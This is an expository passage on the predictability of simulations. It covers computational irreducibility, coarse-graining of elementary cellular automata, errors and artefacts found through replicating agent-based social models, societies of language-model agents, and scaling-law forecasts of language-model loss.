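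The mathematician Rudy Rucker seems to have taken irreducibility to mean that there is no formula like the one in C. But a process without such a formula can still be predictable. Even if C did not exist, B would predict the result of A long before A had finished.

Hervé Zwirn proposed a stricter definition, under which a process is irreducible if no other method has a lower order of growth and every other method has to pass through close approximations of the same intermediate steps. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that a lower order of growth guarantees a faster method only when *n* is large enough. He constructs a wasteful version of B that has the same order of growth but is slower than A for roughly the first ten generations. A process that is irreducible by Zwirn's definition may therefore still be predictable over any period we care about.

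Other researchers have linked irreducibility to problems such as finding the shortest route around a set of towns. Nobody has a fast method that solves these problems exactly in every case, but fast methods can find a nearly shortest route, which is often good enough.

Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility rules out only predictions that cover all cases, extend over unlimited time, or are completely precise and certain. Scientists never predict to those standards. He illustrates this with two weather forecasters who each call six out of ten rainy days correctly. One is always 90% confident and the other always 60%. The Brier score measures the gap between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened, from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). The confident forecaster scores 0.66 and the cautious one 0.48. Both can predict the weather to some degree, but the cautious one does it better.

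Tabatabaei Ghomi then presents Bedau with a dilemma. If weak emergence means that perfect prediction is impossible without simulation, every physical system is weakly emergent, because nobody predicts any physical system perfectly. If the standard for prediction is lower, irreducibility no longer guarantees that prediction will fail. According to Tabatabaei Ghomi, Bedau later specified that he meant accurate and complete derivations, and allowed that emergence comes in degrees. Tabatabaei Ghomi thinks the first change makes the idea trivial. He objects to the second because the amount of computation a derivation needs depends partly on the formal language we choose.

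### A reply for Bedau

The charge of triviality is weaker against a definition meant for simulations than against one meant for the weather, where measurements always contain errors. A cellular automaton has no measurement error, and perfect predictions about it are common. The argument about the glider gives the exact state of every cell at every later step, and the shortcut for rule 90 is equally exact. So even if we require perfect predictions, Bedau's definition still separates some simulated behaviour from the rest.

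Prediction can be hard even when it doesn't require precision. Whether the R pentomino grows forever is a yes-or-no question about the whole pattern, but nobody has a way to answer it without running the pattern.

Bedau can also accept approximate predictions such as his law about gliders. People estimate the *k* in this law by running many random patterns, so a forecaster who uses it relies on earlier simulations. An approximate prediction of this kind doesn't show that those simulations were unnecessary.

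This reply keeps the definition from being trivial, but it doesn't supply the proof that Bedau lacks. Tabatabaei Ghomi has shown only that an irreducible system *may* have a useful shortcut. People can't tell from either argument whether a particular simulation has one, so they have to look for one.

### From cells to blocks

Physicists can describe a gas by its pressure and temperature without following each molecule. In 2004, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for similar descriptions of all 256 elementary cellular automata, using a method they call coarse-graining (*On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*).

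Take a rule A and divide its row into blocks of *N* cells. Choose a projection P, which turns each block into a single cell and loses some information in doing so. Then look for a new rule B that satisfies

P(A^*N*(*x*)) = B(P(*x*))

for every starting row *x*. On the left, we run the original rule for *N* steps and then project the result. On the right, we project the starting row and then run the new rule for one step. If the two always agree, projecting and evolving *commute*. We can then repeat the argument for as many steps as we like, so anyone who needs only the projected picture can run B and forget about A.

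Rule 146 shows how this works. It belongs to class 3, and its output looks random. Let P turn a block black if all its cells are black, and white otherwise.

Blocks of two don't work. Consider the six cells 00 11 00 and the six cells 01 11 00. Both project to white, black, white. Now apply rule 146 twice and look at the middle pair:

- 001100 becomes 1001 and then 11, which projects to black.
- 011100 becomes 0101 and then 00, which projects to white.

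A coarse start of two adjacent black cells can come from either 1111 or 1001. These lead to different results, so no rule B could be right about both. (Each row loses a cell at both ends because we don't know the neighbours of the outermost cells.)

This problem disappears with blocks of three. Rule 146 produces black only from 111, 100 and 001, so if three adjacent cells are black, each of the three overlapping triples in the five cells above them must be one of these patterns.

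- If the first triple is 001, the second begins with 01, and no triple on the list does.
- If the first triple is 100, the second must be 001. The third then begins with 01, which is impossible.
- If the first triple is 111, the second must be 111, and so must the third.

Three adjacent black cells can therefore come only from five. By the same argument, those five can come only from seven, and those seven only from nine. Conversely, nine adjacent black cells leave three after three steps, because 111 gives 1. So for all 512 possible starts, the middle block is black after three steps exactly when all three blocks were black at the start. In the coarse row, this means a cell is black at the next step exactly when it and both its neighbours are black now, which is rule 128.

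Rule 128 belongs to class 1 and is easy to predict, because a black region loses one cell from each end at every step. Suppose rule 146 starts with a solid black stretch of 1,000 blocks (3,000 cells) between white blocks. The stretch loses two blocks in each coarse step, so it will be gone after 500 coarse steps, or 1,500 steps of the original rule. We can work this out without calculating any of the random-looking activity around it.

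This coarse description is much less informative if each cell starts black or white at random. A block is all black after nine steps only if 21 adjacent cells all started black, which has about a one in two million chance of happening. The coarse row soon turns almost entirely white, although the underlying row of cells looks as random as ever.

In their fuller 2006 account, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of detail that a projection can drop. Irrelevant detail has no lasting effect. For example, they grouped the cells of rule 146 into blocks of six and merged two pairs of the 64 possible blocks, because the difference between the members of each pair dies out within a few steps. The resulting rule has 62 colours and is still about as complex as rule 146. Relevant detail affects the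 future, and its effects can spread without limit, but the projection hides them. The reduction to rule 128 drops relevant detail, which is why the new rule can be so much simpler. Whether that loss matters depends on what we want to know.

### The sixteen rules that resisted

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with the versions of each that result from swapping left with right, black with white, or both:

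| Family | Rules | Wolfram's class |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 30, 86, 135, 149 | 3 |
| Rule 45 | 45, 75, 89, 101 | 3 |
| Rule 106 | 106, 120, 169, 225 | 3 |
| Rule 154 | 154, 166, 180, 210 | 2 |

They didn't know whether these rules have no coarse-graining or their computers were too slow to find one, though by 2006 they suspected the latter. The number of projections to check grows extremely quickly with block size. A block of seven cells has 128 possible patterns, and if each pattern can project to black or white, there are 2^128 projections, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a thousand projections per second, checking them all would take about 10^28 years.

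Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A novel algorithm for coarse-graining of cellular automata*, reduced the computation needed for the search and found that the proportion of elementary rules with a coarse-graining rises strongly as the blocks get larger. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, wrote a program that abandons a projection as soon as part of it violates the condition. On an ordinary laptop, they checked every pair of elementary rules with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new reductions of one elementary rule to another, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for the sixteen rules. They list whether these rules have a coarse-graining as an open question, and point out that nobody has a general method for proving that one rule doesn't reduce to another at any block size.

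### Successful reductions that predict nothing

Rule 110 is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld showed that it nevertheless reduces to rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step. This prediction is less remarkable than it sounds because the reduction depends on a trick.

Rule 110 can never produce the pattern 01010, where 0 is white and 1 is black. Its table gives a white cell only when the three cells above are 000, 100 or 111. If a white cell comes from 000 or 100, the next triple begins with 00, so it must be 001 for the next cell to be black. The triple after that begins with 01, which always gives black. So in any run of white, black, white, the first white cell must come from 111. The pattern 01010 contains two such runs, starting at its first and third cells. Those two cells must both come from 111, which means five adjacent cells in the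 row above are black. The second cell would then also come from 111 and be white, but the pattern requires it to be black.

If we group cells into blocks of five and project 01010 to black and every other block to white, the coarse row is entirely white after one coarse step and stays white, whatever the starting row. Projecting and evolving commute, but we learn only that 01010 never comes back, and Israeli and Goldenfeld call this example trivial.

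The same trick works for any rule that can't produce some pattern, because we can always choose blocks large enough to contain the missing pattern. This casts doubt on the significance of the figure of 240. Only 30 of the 256 elementary rules can produce every pattern. Each of the other 226 can be reduced to rule 0 at some block size, however complicated its behaviour. Of the 30, 14 are simple sums, which allow the same kind of shortcut as rule 90. The other 16 are exactly the rules for which no coarse-graining was found.

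Rule 30 shows why the trick fails for the other sixteen rules. Changing the colour of a cell's left neighbour always changes the cell's next colour, so we can construct a previous row for any pattern. We choose the two rightmost cells freely and work leftwards, giving each new cell the colour that produces the result we need. Since every pattern has a previous row, rule 30 can't reduce to rule 0 with blocks of any size. All sixteen rules have this property for the left or right neighbour. We therefore learn very little from the count of 240 about how many rules are usefully predictable, and we have to judge each reduction by what it predicts.

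Some reductions predict a good deal. Rule 184 is a model of traffic on a single-lane road, in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of two and gave each block one of three colours, for no cars, one car or two. The resulting coarse rule shows where the road is empty, where traffic flows freely and where it is jammed. They also studied a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Albert and Culik, whose rule table is only partly specified. If the unspecified entries are filled so that cells keep their colour, the automaton reduces to a four-colour rule in which nothing ever changes, though the coarse picture still records three kinds of lasting structure in the original.

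Israeli and Goldenfeld also tried to exclude the trick in tests on randomly generated rules. They required the projection to send half of all states to black and half to white, so that it couldn't single out one missing state. They still found a valid projection for nearly every rule whose table had a short enough description. They argue that any rule has such a description when we view it in large blocks, because a short program can generate the whole table. This gives some support to the idea that large-scale behaviour is often simple, but they present the link as a conjecture, and a projection that splits the states equally may still not answer a question anybody has.

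### Starting from the question

It is sensible to start by writing down the question and how precise the answer has to be, because "What will this simulation do?" is too vague to have a shortcut. A question like "Where will the traffic jams be after 10,000 steps, to within two cells?" is specific enough to suggest what a coarse description must keep, in this case the number of cars in each block. That description is useless, however well it commutes, if we need to know the position of every car.

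A shortcut is useful when each run takes a lot of time or computing power, when there are too many possible starting states to try, or when the question is whether something will *ever* happen. Predicting the fate of the R pentomino in advance would save almost no work, because anyone can run it for 1,103 steps.

If a shortcut is worth having, we can first look for exact repetition, like that of the glider or the ant's highway. We run the system until a state recurs, perhaps in a new position, and then extrapolate. If nothing recurs, we can try a coarse description that keeps only what the question mentions. For a small automaton, a computer can test the description against every possible block. We can't do that for a large simulation, but we can look for failures like the one with blocks of two. We run pairs of starting states that differ in detail but have the same coarse description. If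 their coarse descriptions later differ, we have left out something that matters. If they never do, we have some evidence that the description works, though an untested pair could still show that it doesn't.

We also need to check that the description gives different answers in the cases we want to distinguish. For example, the reduction of rule 110 to rule 0 passes every commutation test but fails this one.

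When no coarse description works, a frequency may be good enough. If we run 10,000 random Life patterns and count those that produce a glider, we can estimate the share of such patterns that do to within about one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The estimate holds only for patterns generated the same way, because a different density of live cells may give a different share. If the question is about one particular pattern and no coarse description can answer it, we have to run that pattern.

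## Finding out why a simulation produced its result

Running a simulation shows what happens, but not why. If the result is surprising, the modeller also has to work out whether a coding mistake caused it. In *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences* (2003), the political scientist Robert Axelrod recalls that one result of his model of how culture spreads was so counterintuitive that he spent several weeks finding out whether it came from the model or from a bug.

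An expert could recognize a wrong diagnosis from MYCIN, but someone exploring an artificial society usually has no correct answer to compare the result with. Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) note in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* that there would be little point in running most of these models if their builders knew the results in advance.

### Errors and artefacts

Galán and colleagues define an error as a mismatch between what the developer thinks the model is and what it actually is. For example, a programmer might intend to update every agent but write code that updates only some of them.

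An artefact occurs when the program does what the developer meant, but the developer is wrong about which assumption causes the result. Every model has core assumptions, which the modeller wants to study, and accessory assumptions, which are needed only to make the program run. For instance, a modeller may divide land into squares because the program needs a layout. If an important result disappears when the squares become hexagons, the squares helped produce it, and anyone who attributed it to the core assumptions was looking at an artefact. A surprise that is neither an error nor an artefact is a real consequence of the core assumptions.

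Whether something counts as an error depends on what the programmer intended. On most computers, 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 comes out slightly below zero, because the machine stores these numbers in binary with a limited number of digits. That is the correct answer under the usual standard for computer arithmetic. But if agents in a model go bankrupt when their wealth falls below zero, an agent that earns 0.6 and spends 0.4 and then 0.2 will go bankrupt, which the modeller surely didn't intend. *The Ghost in the Model* (Polhill, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2003) studied such effects in two published models.

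Verification means checking a model for errors, and validation means checking whether it is good enough for its purpose. A model with an artefact can pass verification because its code is correct. But it may still mislead researchers about causes in the real world, which social simulations are usually meant to find.

Automatic searches can expose errors in a simulation. In digital evolution, a program generates designs, scores each one in a simulation and breeds new designs from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020) collects researchers' stories about the method. In one, Robert Feldt used it to look for ways to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with better scores for gentler forces. Some designs soon scored almost perfectly because they applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as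 zero. In reality, that force would have killed the pilot.

In another case, the simulator calculated the movement of swimming creatures in small time steps, which was accurate enough for ordinary motion. When creatures twitched small body parts very fast, the calculation errors added up and gave them free energy, which pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. Breeding from the highest scorers favours creatures that exploit any flaw that raises the score, so an excellent result from an optimised design deserves more suspicion than the same result from a hand-drawn one.

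### Checking the program

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work. The modeller tests the parts, reproduces the run, and gets somebody else to rewrite the program, which mainly catches errors. To find artefacts, the modeller then varies the parameters and the incidental choices, and finally removes parts of the model until the effect disappears.

Galán and colleagues recommend testing the parts of a simulation with extreme cases that have obvious answers, such as a run with no agents or very few. Researchers can sometimes check a component mathematically. Ehrentreich did this for a well-known artificial stock market and showed that its mutation step introduced an upward bias. Checking that the overall output looks reasonable isn't enough. Galán and colleagues quote Axtell and Epstein's warning that large-scale patterns often survive changes in how individual agents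 behave, which makes bugs harder to notice.

To reproduce a run, the modeller needs the same code, parameters and seed (the number that starts the random number generator). The results should be identical. The next step is to run the simulation with different seeds, and Axelrod recommends several dozen runs. If a pattern appears in one run but in none of 30 new ones, the modeller can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 10% of runs.

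Rewriting the simulation is more work. Another programmer starts from the published description and avoids looking at the code, so the same mistake is unlikely to appear twice, and gaps in the description become obvious. *Making Models Match* (Wilensky and Rand, 2007) reports that, apart from a few classics, most agent-based models have never been replicated by anyone but the original developer.

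Axelrod and two colleagues rewrote eight models, including Life. They found descriptions that left out the order in which agents update or what happens in a tie, and one that gave the wrong condition for ending a run. One discrepancy arose because 9/3 exactly equaled 2 + 1 on one computer but not on another. None of these problems made a major difference to the published conclusions.

When a description was ambiguous, researchers replicating published simulations sometimes tried both readings and kept the one that matched the published data. Axelrod calls this dangerous because five ambiguities with two readings each allow 32 possible programs, and one of them may match by luck. Radax and Rengs found several ambiguities when they replicated a model by Joshua Epstein. They got similar behaviour but only some of the same numbers, which suggests that the original contained assumptions nobody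 had written down.

### Two versions of a culture model

Researchers also carefully replicated Axelrod's culture model. The model is a square grid of villages, each with five cultural attributes, such as language or dress. Each attribute takes one of 15 values, initially chosen at random. At each step, the program picks a village, one of its neighbours and an attribute. If the two villages have the same value for that attribute, the first copies the second's value for one of the attributes on which they differ. Neighbours with more in common therefore influence each other more often, and neighbours with nothing in common never do. The run ends when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different.

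Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, rebuilt this model inside Sugarscape, a much larger simulation whose agents can also move, eat, trade and fight. They had to decide what would count as the same result, and distinguished three standards:

- Numerical identity means exactly the same numbers, which is unrealistic if the programs use chance differently.
- Distributional equivalence means that statistical tests can't tell the two sets of results apart.
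- Relational equivalence means that the results show the same relationships, such as a quantity that falls as the population grows.

They aimed for distributional equivalence and got it in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was the 20 × 20 grid, where Axelrod's program ended with an average of 16.25 cultural regions and the Sugarscape version with 9.23.

The team traced the gap to the order of turns. Sugarscape gave every village one turn before any village had a second, while Axelrod's program drew a village at random for each turn. The team had noticed this difference beforehand but thought it too small to matter, because they expected most villages to get one turn per round and only a few to get none or several. But 400 random draws from 400 villages give about 37% of the villages no turn, 37% exactly one, and 26% two or more. When Axtell changed Sugarscape to random draws, its average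 rose to 14.8 and all 12 comparisons matched.

So the exact number of regions depends on an accessory assumption. But Axelrod's most surprising finding, that the number of regions first rises and then falls as the grid gets larger, appeared under both orders.

Axtell and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their test. They counted two sets of results as equivalent if they couldn't find a significant difference, which is harder to find in a small sample. Someone could therefore get an inaccurate replication to pass by doing very few runs. Axelrod later advised deciding in advance how large a difference would matter, then doing enough runs to detect it.

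The team also changed which agents could meet. With 100 fixed villages, Axelrod's program ended with about 20 cultures. When 100 agents could move around a larger grid, the average fell to 1.1, and when the program paired them at random regardless of location, all ten runs ended with a single culture. In this model, different cultures survive in the long run only if completely different agents have *no* chance of influencing each other. A reader who saw only the original results might think that a preference for similar neighbours was enough to preserve diversity. The whole comparison took about 60 hours, not counting the writing.

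### Helping strangers or helping copies

A replication can reproduce most of the published numbers and still overturn the explanation. In 2001, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod reported that agents can evolve to help others who will never repay them. Each of their 100 agents has a tag (a number between 0 and 1) and a tolerance. An agent helps another it meets if their tags differ by no more than its own tolerance. In the standard setting, helping lowers the giver's score by 0.1 and raises the receiver's by 1. At the end of a generation, the program compares each agent with another chosen at random and copies the higher scorer, with occasional mutations.

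For *Replication, Replication and Replication* (2003), Edmonds and Hales wrote two separate versions of this model. With three or more meetings per generation at the standard cost, both versions produced rates of helping within 0.3 percentage points of the published ones. With two meetings, the published rate was 4.3%, but both new versions gave 42.6%. Since the new versions agreed with each other, the discrepancy probably came from the original.

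The published description didn't mention what happens when two agents have equal scores. Edmonds and Hales tried three rules for ties, and one of them closely reproduced the original figures. They then made further changes to find out what the helping depended on. These are some of their results:

| Version | Helping, two meetings | Helping, three meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 4.3% | 73.6% |
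| Ties settled at random | 42.6% | 73.7% |
| Ties won by the current agent | 4.4% | 73.7% |
| Ties won by the randomly chosen agent | 49.6% | 73.7% |
| Help only if the tag difference is strictly less than tolerance | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tolerance fixed at zero, random ties | 65.4% | 75.3% |
| Slight noise when copying tags, random ties | 3.1% | 4.0% |

With three meetings, the rule for ties makes no difference, but the changes in the last three rows have large effects. With tolerance fixed at zero, agents can help only those with exactly the same tag, yet they help slightly more than before. If copying a tag adds a little noise, so that parents and offspring are similar but not identical, helping almost disappears. So the agents were helping exact copies of themselves, and similarity mattered little.

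The strict comparison suggests why the agents kept helping. Under the original rule, an agent can't refuse to help an exact copy, because a difference of zero is never more than its tolerance. Under the strict rule, an agent with zero tolerance helps nobody but still receives help. Its descendants presumably take over, and helping stops.

Tolerance may still have had a role in the original program. If the current agent wins ties and tolerance is zero, helping stays at 0.0% with three meetings. This is probably because no two agents start with identical tags, so none of them help, all scores are equal, and every agent replaces itself. Some tolerance would then be needed to produce the first copies, but not to sustain helping.

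Riolo and his colleagues concluded that donating to others with "sufficiently similar" tags can establish cooperation. Edmonds and Hales narrowed this to *compulsory* donation to others with *identical* tags, where groups of agents can copy themselves exactly. They also concluded that nobody can trust a simulation without an independent replication. That seems right for explanations, although Axelrod's eight replications suggest that published conclusions often hold when replicated.

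Another of Axelrod's models, from his 1986 study of how social norms evolve, did worse when Galan and Izquierdo (2005) tried to replicate it in *Appearances can be deceiving*. They could get the opposite results by running the model for longer, slightly changing some parameters, or changing some of its arbitrary assumptions.

### Does everybody move at once?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is tempted to defect whatever the other does. Martin Nowak and Robert May put a version of this game on a grid in *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos* (1992). Each player plays with its eight neighbours and itself. A cooperator gets 1 for each cooperator it plays with, a defector gets *b* for each cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. All players then update at once, each copying the highest scorer among its neighbours and itself.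 When *b* is between 1.8 and 2, a single defector in a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators produces a constantly changing symmetrical pattern in which both types survive.

In *Evolutionary games and computer simulations*, Huberman and Glance (1993) ran the same world but updated one player at a time, in random order. Within about a hundred generations, every player was defecting. Huberman and Glance argued that simultaneous updating was unrealistic, because most societies have no global clock that makes everybody act at once.

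We can work out by hand why the order matters. On a long, straight border between cooperators and defectors, each defector has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3*b*, which is less than 6. Each cooperator on the border has three defecting neighbours and scores 6. If everyone updates together, the whole row of defectors switches to cooperating, and the border stays straight as cooperation advances.

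Now suppose only one of those defectors switches. The defectors on either side of it gain a cooperating neighbour, which raises their scores to 4*b*, more than 7.2. The best score among the cooperators they can copy is 7, so they stay as they are. If the new cooperator's turn comes next, it copies one of them and switches back. Cooperators can advance steadily along a straight border only if the defectors there switch at the same time.

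Defection can spread one player at a time. A defector at the corner of a block has five cooperating neighbours and scores 5*b*, which is more than 9. No cooperator can score more than 9, so any neighbour whose turn comes next will defect.

This explains the result, but only for *b* between 1.8 and 2. If *b* is between 1 and 1.125, a lone defector scores less than 9 and each of its neighbours can copy a cooperator who scores 9, so the defector never spreads under either kind of updating. In their reply, *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation* (1994), Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May reported more broadly that cooperators and defectors can also coexist over a range of values of *b* when players update one at a time.

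Both sides were partly right. The changing patterns that Nowak and May found for high *b* depended on simultaneous updating, but the more general claim that living on a grid can protect cooperators did not. Random order also doesn't always favour defection. In a run of a related game on EvoLudo, an online collection of evolutionary games, updating one player at a time leads to *more* cooperation.

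It also depends on what the model represents. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* explains that simultaneous updating can represent generations that don't overlap, and random updating generations that do. For insects that all breed and die in the same season, simultaneous updating may be a core assumption rather than an accessory one. Huberman and Glance themselves found that cooperation increased when players responded to out-of-date scores, and increased further with longer delays. A modeller who doesn't know how real players time their moves should therefore try several schemes and be wary of any conclusion that holds under only one.

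### Mild preferences and separate neighbourhoods

The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation produces a surprising result that really does follow from its assumptions. Two kinds of agent live on a grid with some empty squares. An agent is content if more than a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise, it moves to an empty square where it would be content.

With eight neighbours, an agent needs at least three of its own kind. If equal numbers of each kind start in random positions, the chance of having fewer than three is 37 in 256, or about 14%, so most agents are satisfied before anyone moves. An evenly mixed pattern could also satisfy everybody. If the two kinds alternate like the squares of a chessboard, each agent away from the edge has four neighbours of its own kind.

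But the agents end up segregated. In the version supplied with NetLogo, a popular program for agent-based models, agents that want at least 30% of their neighbours to be like them end up with about 70% on average.

This happens because one move can cause another. Suppose three of an agent's eight neighbours are of its own kind, and one of those three leaves. The agent now has two out of seven, or 29%, so the rule makes it move too. Agents also move to places where their own kind is already fairly common, which makes those places more uniform. No agent moves because too many of its neighbours are like it, so nothing in the rule reverses the process.

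Anyone reimplementing this model from Axelrod's essay could get the rule wrong, because the essay describes a family as moving only if more than a third of its neighbours are *different*. A family with eight neighbours would then need at least six of its own kind, and 86% of families would be discontented at the start. A programmer who followed this description would be modelling strong preferences, so separate neighbourhoods would be no surprise. If they appeared, the programmer might easily report a successful replication.

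### Does growing a pattern explain it?

Joshua Epstein, who built Sugarscape with Axtell, wrote in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science* (1999) that "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." Growing a pattern means putting agents in a suitable environment, letting them interact by local rules and seeing whether the pattern appears. Epstein was criticizing economists who prove that a market has an equilibrium, a state that nobody has a reason to leave, without showing that traders would ever reach it. Schelling's model supports his point, because the chessboard pattern is an equilibrium but agents who start in random positions don't reach it.

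Epstein's claim that explaining a pattern requires growing it is too strong if growing it means running a simulation. The argument about rule 146 explains why a solid black region shrinks by two blocks per coarse step, and a reader can follow it without running anything. Epstein could reply that this argument also starts from the micro-rule, and that he regards every run as a kind of deduction. His claim would then be only that an explanation has to show how the micro-rules lead to the pattern. That is more plausible, but it gives simulation a special role only where the result is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense and can't be derived any other way.

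Growing a pattern is also not enough to explain it. People have grown the ant's highway many times and still can't say why it appears. Epstein accepts this and calls rules that can grow a pattern only a *candidate* explanation.

A more serious difficulty is that very different rules can grow the same pattern. Separate neighbourhoods could result from mild preferences, strong preferences, differences in income, or landlords who discriminate. Schelling showed that mild preferences are sufficient, which refutes anyone who infers from a segregated city that its residents must be intolerant. He didn't show what caused segregation in any actual city, and a better replication of his model wouldn't show it either. (Trained networks present a similar problem, because more than one explanation can fit the same behaviour.)

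*Pattern-Oriented Modeling of Agent-Based Complex Systems* (Grimm, Revilla, Berger and colleagues, 2005) describes how ecologists narrow down the candidate rules. They look for a model that reproduces several patterns at once, at different scales, because many rules can produce any one pattern but fewer can produce them all. For example, Railsback and Harvey compared three rules for how simulated trout choose where to feed: maximise current growth, maximise the current chance of survival, or maximise prospects over a longer period. Only the long-term rule reproduced all six patterns of behaviour known from real trout, such as moving to the edge of the stream during floods.

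The same approach could help with segregation. Strong preferences should generally produce more uniform neighbourhoods than mild ones, and discrimination by landlords should affect who applies for homes and who gets them. Checking a rule against several patterns can't prove that no other rule would fit, but a wrong rule is less likely to match them all. The patterns have to be fairly independent for this to work, and the modeller shouldn't have tuned the model to all of them beforehand.

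In *Simulation Models as Opaque Thought Experiments* (2000), Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock compare a simulation to a thought experiment, which draws out the consequences of some assumptions. But we usually can't follow the reasoning from assumptions to conclusion in a simulation, as we can in an ordinary thought experiment, so we have to explain the result before we can use it to explain anything else. Di Paolo and his colleagues recommend that modellers first explore the model to find its regularities, then form hypotheses about what causes them and test these with experiments on the model, and only then relate the findings to the world.

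Edmonds and Hales did this when they added noise to the copied tags. If similar agents had really been helping each other, a little noise would have made little difference. This kind of work probably has to come before the ecologists' method, because a model can match a lot of data even when its author is wrong about how it works.

### Societies of language-model agents

In a newer kind of simulation, a language model decides what each agent does. The builder writes a short description of a person, and the model produces that person's posts, votes or purchases. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed this work in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) and found that many studies had validated their simulations only by judging whether the behaviour was believable. In their view, even the most rigorous validation failed to show that a simulation was accurate enough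 for its purpose. They expect language models to make the old problems of agent-based modelling worse.

Believability is a weak test here because language models learn from human writing. They can produce plausible behaviour for almost any character, even in a society that develops in a completely unrealistic way.

The usual checks are also harder when language models play the agents. In Schelling's model, we can raise the agents' threshold from one third to one half and know that nothing else has changed. If we change "fairly tolerant" to "very tolerant" in an agent's description, the agent may also become younger, richer or more talkative, and nobody can find out by reading the code. Reimplementing the simulation with another language model replaces every agent's micro-rule at once. If a company withdraws the model behind a published result, nobody can reproduce the original run.

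These simulations can still show that something is sufficient to produce a result, as Schelling's does. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg built a minimal social network whose users could only post, repost and follow one another. Echo chambers formed, a small elite got most of the attention, and polarised voices gained extra visibility, without a sophisticated algorithm for recommending posts. This suggests that such an algorithm isn't necessary for these problems, at least among agents of this kind, though people might behave differently.

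A 2025 dispute shows how hard it can be to recognise an artefact in these systems. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents each chose a name from a list and scored if their choices matched. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds, yet whole populations settled on a single name. They settled on some names more often than others even when individual agents showed no initial preference, so testing the agents one by one would not have revealed the bias.

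Barrie and Törnberg replied in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models recognised the game from their training data, which includes published research on it, and reproduced the known outcome. If so, the convention came from the literature rather than the interaction. Ashery and his colleagues answered that contamination is a real concern but doesn't rule out genuine group dynamics, and that the dynamics they observed differed from model to model.

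Recognising the game could explain why the agents expect to agree, but it doesn't so easily explain which name wins, or why the winner varies between models. So the objection is stronger against the general finding that conventions form than against the details. It also matters less to someone studying how groups of language models behave, because whatever the models learned in training is part of the system under study. For someone who wants to learn about people, what the models learned is an accessory assumption that may have produced the result. A researcher could test for this by inventing a game whose outcome doesn't appear in any published work, and comparing the agents' behaviour with that of human players.

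## Forecasting what a trained network will do

Companies that train language models want to know how a network will perform and behave before they pay to train it. They may ask about its average error on text, its score on a named test, or a particular behaviour, such as telling a user how to make a poison. Builders can forecast average error well. They can forecast scores on some tests but not others. Forecasts of particular behaviours are rougher, and usually start from a finished network.

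### Average error on text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if *q* is 0.5 and 4.61 if *q* is 0.01. Builders forecast the average loss over a large body of text that the model was not trained on.

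A scaling law is a formula that people fit to small networks and use to calculate this average for larger ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, describe the most widely used form, which is equivalent to

L(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that no network can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the losses from having too few weights and too little data. The constants come from the fit.

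Training takes an amount of computation, *C*, that is proportional to *N* × *D*. For a given *C*, the best choice of *N* grows as *C*^(β/(α+β)). If we substitute this into the formula, both shrinking terms fall at the same rate:

L(*C*) = *E* + *K*/*C*^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys published scaling laws, gives γ as about 0.154. Since 10^−0.154 is about 0.70, ten times as much compute cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 30%.

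Suppose a company trains three small networks with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and gets losses of 2.700, 2.402 and 2.192. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.298 and the second by 0.210, about 70% as much. If the law holds, the next four tenfold increases will lower it by 0.147, 0.103, 0.072 and 0.050. A network with a million units of compute, 10,000 times as much as the largest of the three, should reach a loss of about 1.82. Because each reduction is about 70% of the one before, the loss will never fall below about 1.70, however much compute the company uses.

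Small mistakes grow when we extrapolate this far. If the company had trained the middle network slightly badly and got 2.412 instead of 2.402, the same calculation would give 1.72. An error of 0.01 in one measurement would change the forecast by 0.10.

Real forecasters use more than three networks, but bad training settings are still a serious problem. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to networks of 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on networks of up to 268 million. With only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not recover a usable law. With 64 they could see one, but it extrapolated poorly. They needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small networks are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

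Earlier researchers disagreed about what the laws implied. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that builders with more compute should increase the number of weights much faster than the amount of data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. According to Lourie and colleagues, later work traced the disagreement to choices such as which weights to count and how to tune the small networks. Meanwhile, companies following the 2020 advice had trained large models on too little data.

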